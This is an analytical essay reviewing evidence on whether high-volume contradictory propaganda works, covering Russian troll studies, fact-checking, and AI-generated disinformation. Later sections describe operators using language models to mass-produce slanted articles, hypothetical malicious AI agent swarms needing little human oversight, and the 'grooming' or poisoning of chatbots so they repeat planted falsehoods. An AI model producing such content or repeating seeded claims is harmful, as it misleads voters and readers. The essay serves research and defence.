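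The evidence Wilde cites is mixed. Damian Ruck and colleagues reported in 2019 that the Internet Research Agency's activity on Twitter predicted movements in the 2016 election polls. Dov Levin's historical studies suggest that great powers' interventions in foreign elections can affect the result, though these interventions include threats and campaign money as well as spreading scandal and disinformation. Wilde concludes that the question is unsettled, and argues that if researchers can't work out how media influence people, foreign governments probably can't either.

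That inference is weaker than it looks. A propagandist who doesn't know what will persuade people still has a good reason to try many stories at once and repeat the ones that spread. Paul and Courtney explained the contradictions in roughly this way in 2016. Wilde's argument is stronger when he cites studies of what happened to people who encountered the propaganda.

The most detailed of these is *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023). The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,496 Americans who had agreed to share their Twitter account names with the researchers. It surveyed them three times between April and October 2016, then asked them after the election how they had voted. Eady and colleagues collected 1.2 billion posts from all the accounts these people followed and used Twitter's lists to identify those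 from Russian trolls.

They estimate that 32 million Americans had at least one Russian post in their feeds in the eight months before the election. But 1% of the respondents, about fifteen people, accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians, and the median respondent's feed contained none. People who called themselves strong Republicans, most of whom would presumably have voted for Trump anyway, received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did.

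The researchers then checked whether people who had received more Russian posts changed more between the first survey and the last. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in respondents' positions on eight issues, their ideology, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or their votes. They estimated from a model that the exposure people actually had, compared with none, moved the vote 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him. The upper end is about the size of Trump's margin in Wisconsin, but Clinton would have needed other states too, and only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter.

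This is good evidence against a large effect from trolls on Twitter, but it has limits, most of which the authors state. Nobody assigned the Russian posts at random, so the study can't establish cause. The researchers knew which posts had entered a feed, but not which ones people read. They did not study Facebook, images and videos, or the hacked Democratic emails. Because a small group of committed Republicans received most of the posts, the result depends heavily on them, and we can infer little from it about how the same posts would have affected undecided voters.

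RAND's *Russian Propaganda Hits its Mark* (2020) describes a randomised experiment with more than 1,500 Facebook users, who saw real memes that Russian trolls had circulated in the 2016 campaign. Some participants also saw a short media-literacy video or a label identifying the source as Russian. The memes produced strong reactions along partisan lines, which RAND warned might deepen political divisions. The researchers concluded that the content worked at least partly as the Russians intended.

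"Hits its mark" is a generous description of this result, because a partisan who clicks "like" on a meme that flatters his side hasn't shown that it changed his opinions. The experiment also guaranteed that everyone saw the memes, whereas Eady and colleagues found that most people on Twitter saw few such posts or none. The two studies are compatible, because Russian trolls could write posts that partisans reacted to and still fail to reach many people whose minds they might have changed. *Russian Disinformation Campaigns on Twitter* (2020) analysed more than two million replies from real users to the trolls' tweets and found that the trolls had succeeded in getting into distinct online communities, which is again evidence of engagement but not of persuasion.

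Neither study tests the model as a whole. To do that, researchers would have to compare one false story with several contradictory ones, or one channel with many, and see which had more effect.

### Whether it causes confusion instead

A defender of the model can reply that votes were the wrong thing to measure, because the aim was to cause confusion and distrust. *The psychology of (dis)information*, a report on five recent cases, says that disinformation can achieve some of its makers' goals "simply through its existence, regardless of its believability". Eady and colleagues measured issue positions, polarisation and votes, but not whether people had given up on finding out what was true.

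Confusion and distrust are harder to measure than a vote. People vote on a known date for a known candidate, but trust declines over years, for reasons that include wars, recessions and dishonest politicians at home. Researchers would need to know how much people trusted the news before the propaganda reached them, and to compare them with similar people whom it never reached. This difficulty also makes the claim that propaganda causes confusion and distrust suspiciously hard to disprove. If researchers count people who believe the propaganda as persuaded and those who don't as confused, no result could show that it failed.

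The Salisbury case is a rough test of whether such propaganda works, and the propaganda did badly. British opinion polls showed from early on that many people blamed Russia, despite the 20 narratives. RT did better with its own audience at first. The 60 videos in its YouTube playlist about Skripal drew more than 1.6 million views and about 32,000 upvotes, against 4,200 downvotes. But after the interview with the suspects, 74% of the comments that Hutchings and colleagues analysed under the English version challenged the two men's story, and some viewers wrote that they had believed the Russian government until they watched it. Over 70% of the top hundred comments on the Russian version ridiculed the suspects or Russia. YouTube commenters are not typical of other people, and trolls may have written some of the early comments. But an audience that had stopped caring what was true would not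 have reacted like this to an implausible alibi.

Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had succeeded. People who believed that Russia had decided the 2016 election had a reason to doubt the result, and that doubt may have made them readier to accept claims of fraud in 2020. The study doesn't test this conjecture. If it is right, though, warnings about the extraordinary power of Russian propaganda, including some that use Paul and Matthews's phrase, have added to distrust and so helped the propagandists. Wilde similarly worries that exaggerated fear of foreign manipulation can itself weaken trust in institutions and make leaders lose faith in the public.

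### Fact-checking and forewarning

The conclusion that refutation alone isn't enough depends on how well corrections work, so it can hold even if the propaganda is weaker than people feared. When Paul and Matthews wrote, many researchers were pessimistic about corrections. An older review, *Misinformation and Fact checking*, reported that corrections are sometimes ineffective and "can even backfire", partly because repeating a false claim to deny it makes the claim more familiar. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later found no such backfire effect in experiments on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people. Corrections generally moved people towards the facts. They therefore work better on the people they reach than the "squirt gun of truth" metaphor suggests, although they can still arrive late or miss the people who saw the falsehood.

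The evidence for forewarning is encouraging but thin. RAND reported that Facebook users in the 2020 experiment were less likely to "like" a post when they learned that it was part of a foreign campaign. This supports Paul and Matthews's proposal to expose Russian sources, at least where the source is hidden. IREX, RAND's non-profit partner in the study, reported that the short media-literacy messages also reduced engagement, but it had made the messages and so had an interest in the outcome. Fewer likes should limit a post's spread, but they don't show that people believed it less.

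Ukraine has tried forewarning on a much larger scale. After the full-scale invasion of February 2022, Russia ran what RAND calls a "high-volume, and multichannel disinformation campaign" against Ukrainians, Russians and foreign audiences. In September 2024 RAND reported that Ukraine's prewar efforts to debunk Russian stories in advance had laid the groundwork for later successes, and that its efforts against disinformation had largely worked inside the country. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to forewarning, because Ukrainians whose cities were under bombardment had other reasons to disbelieve Moscow. Ukraine did worst with audiences inside Russia, where it had far less chance of giving its own account before they heard Moscow's.

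## Whether AI-generated disinformation fits the model

In January 2020, nearly three years before the release of ChatGPT, Paul and Marek Posard, a military sociologist at RAND, published the essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Manufacturing of Reality*. They warned that adversaries such as Russia could use AI to find out what moves people and exploit it on an unprecedented scale. The essay doesn't mention the firehose of falsehood and makes a different argument.

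### Finding the message that works

In the system Paul and Posard imagined, software sends different messages to different people, records how they react, drops the messages that fail and refines the ones that succeed. The operator can also use data on people's purchases, searches and posts to send a successful message to people similar to those it worked on. Paul and Posard compare this to a generative adversarial network, a pair of AI models in which one produces imitations and the other learns to distinguish them from real examples, so that both improve. In their system, the public's reactions take the place of the second model.

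They acknowledged that people were already doing much of this by hand, and expected AI to increase its speed and scale. Their baseline was the roughly 80,000 posts that Russian operatives put on Facebook in the two years before the 2016 election, apparently with little automation. Some 126 million Americans may have seen those posts. They thought an operator using automation might get the same engagement in days or weeks. Critics later disputed the assumption behind this estimate, that people's attention grows with the supply of posts.

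The 2016 model explains why sending everyone many conflicting stories can work. In Paul and Posard's 2020 essay, the propagandist looks for the story that works on each person. He still needs many messages, but mainly as tests, and he drops those that fail. The essay's historical examples include the Stasi, the East German secret police, whose officers broke into people's homes and rearranged the furniture as part of an effort to destroy the victims' sense of self. The Stasi had to study its victims one at a time, and Paul and Posard feared that AI would make such individual attention easy. The closest idea in Paul's earlier work is his remark with Courtney that Russia makes inconsistent claims to see which ones catch on.

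Leaked documents suggest that a Chinese company, GoLaxy, was using generative AI for influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). A Lawfare podcast describes the company's "Smart Propaganda System", which collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates fake personas. This is close to what Paul and Posard predicted, but a company's account of its own product doesn't show that the messages changed anyone's mind.

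As a defence, Paul and Posard proposed making fake accounts expensive, because an operator needs accounts to send messages from, however good the messages are. Governments could fine platforms that fail to verify identities, or tax platforms for each new account, and platforms could charge a small fee to open one. An honest user would hardly notice the fee, but it would add up for someone opening thousands of accounts, and the payments would leave a trail for investigators. They admitted that platforms had little reason to cooperate, because having many active accounts increases their advertising revenue.

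This defence has the advantage that nobody has to judge whether a post is true or machine-written, but it only hinders operations that depend on large numbers of fake accounts. Linvill and Warren (2023), in *Infektion's Evolution*, describe a Russian campaign that invested little in fake personas and spread its stories partly through a bogus American news site.

### Cheaper volume

Large language models, AI systems that can write fluent text on request, have made the propaganda model's first two features, volume and speed, much cheaper. Musser (2023) estimated the saving for short social media posts in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*. Using reported wages and workloads at Russian troll operations, Musser put the expected cost of a human-written post at about $0.44, with a range of $0.06 to $1.91. A language model could produce one for about a cent.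 The workers in these estimates wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour, consistent with Burkhard's quota of about 11.

An operator who cares about quality also has to pay someone to check the drafts. Let w be the hourly wage, L the number of posts a person can write in an hour, α how many times faster a person can review a draft than write one, c the computing cost of a draft, and p the proportion of drafts that are usable. The language model is then cheaper than a human writer when

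(w/αL + c) / p < w/L

Since c is tiny, the condition is roughly α > 1/p. If, for example, checking is four times as fast as writing, the operator breaks even when about one draft in four is usable. Musser didn't know the true value of α and sampled values between 2 and 10. On average, the operator broke even when about 25% of drafts were usable, and a highly reliable model cut the cost of content by up to 70%.

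Musser also asked whether AI companies could deter propagandists by monitoring customers and closing the accounts of those who misuse their models. Monitoring does little once propagandists can download an open model and run it themselves. If the open model worked 90% as well as the commercial one, even ideal monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts.

These figures date from when GPT-4 was OpenAI's most powerful model. The 25% threshold matters much less now that models write publishable articles in many languages. Some propagandists have also turned to open models, as Musser's analysis suggested they would. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) studied 2,646 French articles from a Russian campaign called Storm-1516 or CopyCop. Their analysis supported an earlier attribution to the open Llama 3 family and suggested that the campaign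 had also used Mistral models. But Musser noted that maintaining the fake accounts used to distribute content often costs more than writing it, which supports Paul and Posard's defence.

DC Weekly, the bogus news site in Linvill and Warren's report, let researchers compare a real campaign before and after it adopted AI. The site posed as an American outlet with invented journalists, and until September 2023 it mostly copied articles from sites such as The Gateway Pundit and RT. It then began using a language model to rewrite stories, and one article carried a notice saying that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Output had fallen in the two months before the switch, so they used the busier period before that as their baseline. They found that the site published 2.4 times as many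 articles a day after adopting AI and covered a wider range of topics.

They then had 880 American adults read articles about the war in Ukraine, chosen from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Both sets substantially increased agreement with the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

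Wack and colleagues can't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time. The saving also differs from the one Musser calculated, because AI didn't replace a team of trolls at DC Weekly. The site had been copying other people's articles, which costs almost nothing. With AI, it could publish text that looked original and put its own slant on stories from mainstream outlets.

More repetition doesn't necessarily persuade more people. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025), Dash, Xu and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase messages that accounts had copied word for word in two American campaigns, one about a stolen election and one about a COVID-19 conspiracy. In an experiment with 1,200 people, neither the copies nor the paraphrases significantly raised belief in the false claims overall. Compared with a control group, people who saw the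 paraphrases thought that more of the public agreed with the campaign's broad claim, but their estimates didn't differ significantly from those of people who saw the copies.

Most participants already disbelieved these claims, which made this a hard test for the illusory truth effect, because the effect is strongest when people are unsure whether a claim is true. Republicans were more inclined to believe the claims, and their belief increased more than Democrats' did after seeing the paraphrases. Dash and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

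### Slant, falsehood and separate audiences

Heppell, Bakir and Bontcheva (2024), in *Lying Blindly*, compare disinformation from language models to the firehose of falsehood, which they describe as an attempt to confuse and overwhelm an audience. The comparison is mainly about scale. Whether the output is false or contradictory still depends on what the operator asks for.

Much of what operators have asked language models to write is not false. DC Weekly's AI articles were largely real news rewritten with a slant, and notes from the language model that remained in the text refer to instructions to be cynical about NATO or to favour Republicans. These articles probably served to make the site look like a working newspaper, so that readers would trust the dozen or more invented stories among them. One invented story claimed that the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxury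 yachts, and members of Congress repeated the claim.

A fake research institute used genuine material in a similar way. Russian users of ChatGPT wrote posts to promote it, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). OpenAI sampled 36 articles from the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some of them real scholarship under the wrong name. The French articles that Icard and colleagues studied were much vaguer, more subjective and more negative than the mainstream press, and cited fewer sources. The model's third feature fits these operators, who had no commitment to truth, but they used AI largely for material that would pass a fact-check or was too vague to test.

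The model's fourth feature, a lack of commitment to consistency, fits less well. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how a French advertising agency used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The agency had Claude rewrite the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences, apparently depending on who was paying. Anthropic found no evidence that any government was directing the agency.

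The 70 sites often contradicted one another, but a reader of only one site might find no contradictions. *Vesti*, by contrast, gave the same viewers all three of its accounts of MH17, so they could notice the contradictions. When an operator keeps his audiences apart, warning readers to look out for contradictions would not help them much. Raising the cost of accounts might not have helped either. The agency promoted its sites with a little over 320 accounts on X, so a fee of $10 each would have cost it about $3,200.

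Governments use the same tools. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, Renée DiResta (2026) reports that Iranian state propagandists used Claude to help write their campaigns' guiding principles and make plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used it to produce articles. Anthropic adds that an employee of a Russian state outlet used Claude for captions and voiceover scripts, at least some of which aired. DiResta thinks AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains uncertain whether they influence public opinion. Anthropic and OpenAI can see only how their own models are used, so their reports may miss operators who run open models.

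### Swarms

An AI swarm is a group of AI agents that carry out an influence operation together. According to *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), the agents in a malicious swarm have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions in real time. They need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

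Such a swarm would combine the volume of a firehose with the constant testing that Paul and Posard described, but in other ways it would be the opposite of a firehose. According to the paper, swarms would keep their stories coherent across many accounts, settle into communities for long periods and gradually shift the discussion. An operator who wanted his agents to pass for members would have good reason to avoid obvious contradictions and a sudden flood of posts.

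Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, report no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are conducting influence operations at scale. They expect people and AI to work together first, with people contributing judgement, local knowledge and credibility, and AI contributing scale, translation and variety. For example, a platform that Anthropic traced to a Turkish company managed about a thousand fake accounts and profiled Malaysian voters by constituency, but Anthropic found no evidence that its content had spread to real communities. The lack of evidence for autonomous swarms is only moderately reassuring, because a successful one would be hard to tell from ordinary users.

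### Chatbots as an audience

Paul and Matthews wrote about human audiences. Hendrix (2026) notes in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that millions of people now use chatbots to look up information about elections. A falsehood can therefore reach people through a chatbot even if they never saw the original post.

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. It was probably AI-generated, and researchers linked it to Storm-1516. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that had posted it. The next morning NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, found that Google's AI Overview, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation. AI Overview cited pages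 that didn't mention the accusation.

Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, wrote of the case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that the chatbots had given the claim "the authority of an answer rather than a post". This could lead people to believe a claim much sooner than the sleeper effect would, since someone who gets it from a chatbot has no distrusted source to forget.

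Brandt attributes the error to a data void, a subject on which reliable information does not yet exist. One video was enough to fill it, so speed mattered more than volume. She proposes that chatbots say when information is scarce or poorly sourced, as many search engines do. She considers it unclear whether Storm-1516 targeted the chatbots or benefited by accident. Five days before the video appeared, Drozdiak (2026) reported concern in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* that foreign rivals might try to "groom" chatbots to influence their answers. Propagandists have written for machines before. Burkhard's team, for example, had to put keywords in its comments for search engines.

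Volume may matter more for the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material. Recorded Future's *Russian Influence Assets Converge on Moldovan Elections* describes the network's Moldovan site as part of a group that researchers had recently identified as poisoning chatbots' output. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. That October, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reported in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review that the four chatbots they tested repeated disinformation in only 5% of answers and referred to Kremlin-linked sites in 8%. The researchers attributed these results to data voids, where reliable sources are scarce, rather than to successful grooming, the deliberate seeding of material for chatbots to repeat.

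The two audits tested different things. NewsGuard chose falsehoods that the network had spread, and in some prompts it treated a claim as true or asked for help spreading it. Its figure is therefore closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary user would encounter. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) says that language models "occasionally" link to material from foreign information operations, which fits the lower figure better.

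### Supply and demand

In 2023 Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They pointed out that more misinformation need not mean more consumption of it. False stories were already plentiful, but most people saw few of them because demand came mainly from a small minority. They also doubted that better writing or personalised messages would make much difference.

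Several recent campaigns support them. Anthropic found that most of the French agency's articles attracted little engagement, and OpenAI found that the fake institute's posts typically had few views, although Telegram channels connected with the operation had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Before Moldova's election in September 2025, Recorded Future (2025) found limited evidence that Russian operations had influenced voters' behaviour. Eady and colleagues found much the same for Russian trolls in 2016. But Anthropic says it stopped the French operation before it could build a real audience, which weakens the agency's failure as evidence.

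The best evidence on the other side is *State-sponsored agenda setting*, a paper that measures how invented stories from Storm-1516 affected discussion of Zelenskyy on X. The researchers tracked eleven stories about his supposed extravagance, including one that his wife had bought a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. Hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before, so they could track that story by counting posts that contained both words. In the first week after a story appeared, posts with its keywords averaged 7.5% of all discussion of Zelenskyy, falling to 1% in the second. The share of posts associating him with corruption rose from 10% to about 17%.

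So a new falsehood can attract attention that it would not otherwise have had. But eleven stories in a year and a half is not the high volume that the model describes. Storm-1516 used influencers to bring each story to communities that wanted to believe it, which is compatible with the view that demand is what matters. The keyword counts also include posts that mocked or corrected the stories.

*Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Linvill and Warren, two of the paper's authors. Linvill said the Russians were not necessarily trying to change what anyone thought, and that "they're trying to change the conversation". Changing the conversation can matter even if nobody changes their mind, because politicians may mistake what people are talking about for what they believe. This claim is also easier to test than the claim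 that propaganda spreads confusion, since the campaign would clearly have failed if nobody had mentioned Cartier.

AI may be more persuasive in conversation than in a flood of posts. In *The Persuasion Machine*, Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand (2026) discuss research in which talking to an AI changed voters' preferences between candidates, and evidence that chatbots can durably reduce belief in conspiracy theories. These results count against Simon, Altay and Mercier's doubts about persuasion, but not against their point about demand. People in an experiment have already agreed to talk to the chatbot, but a propagandist would first have to get voters to do so.
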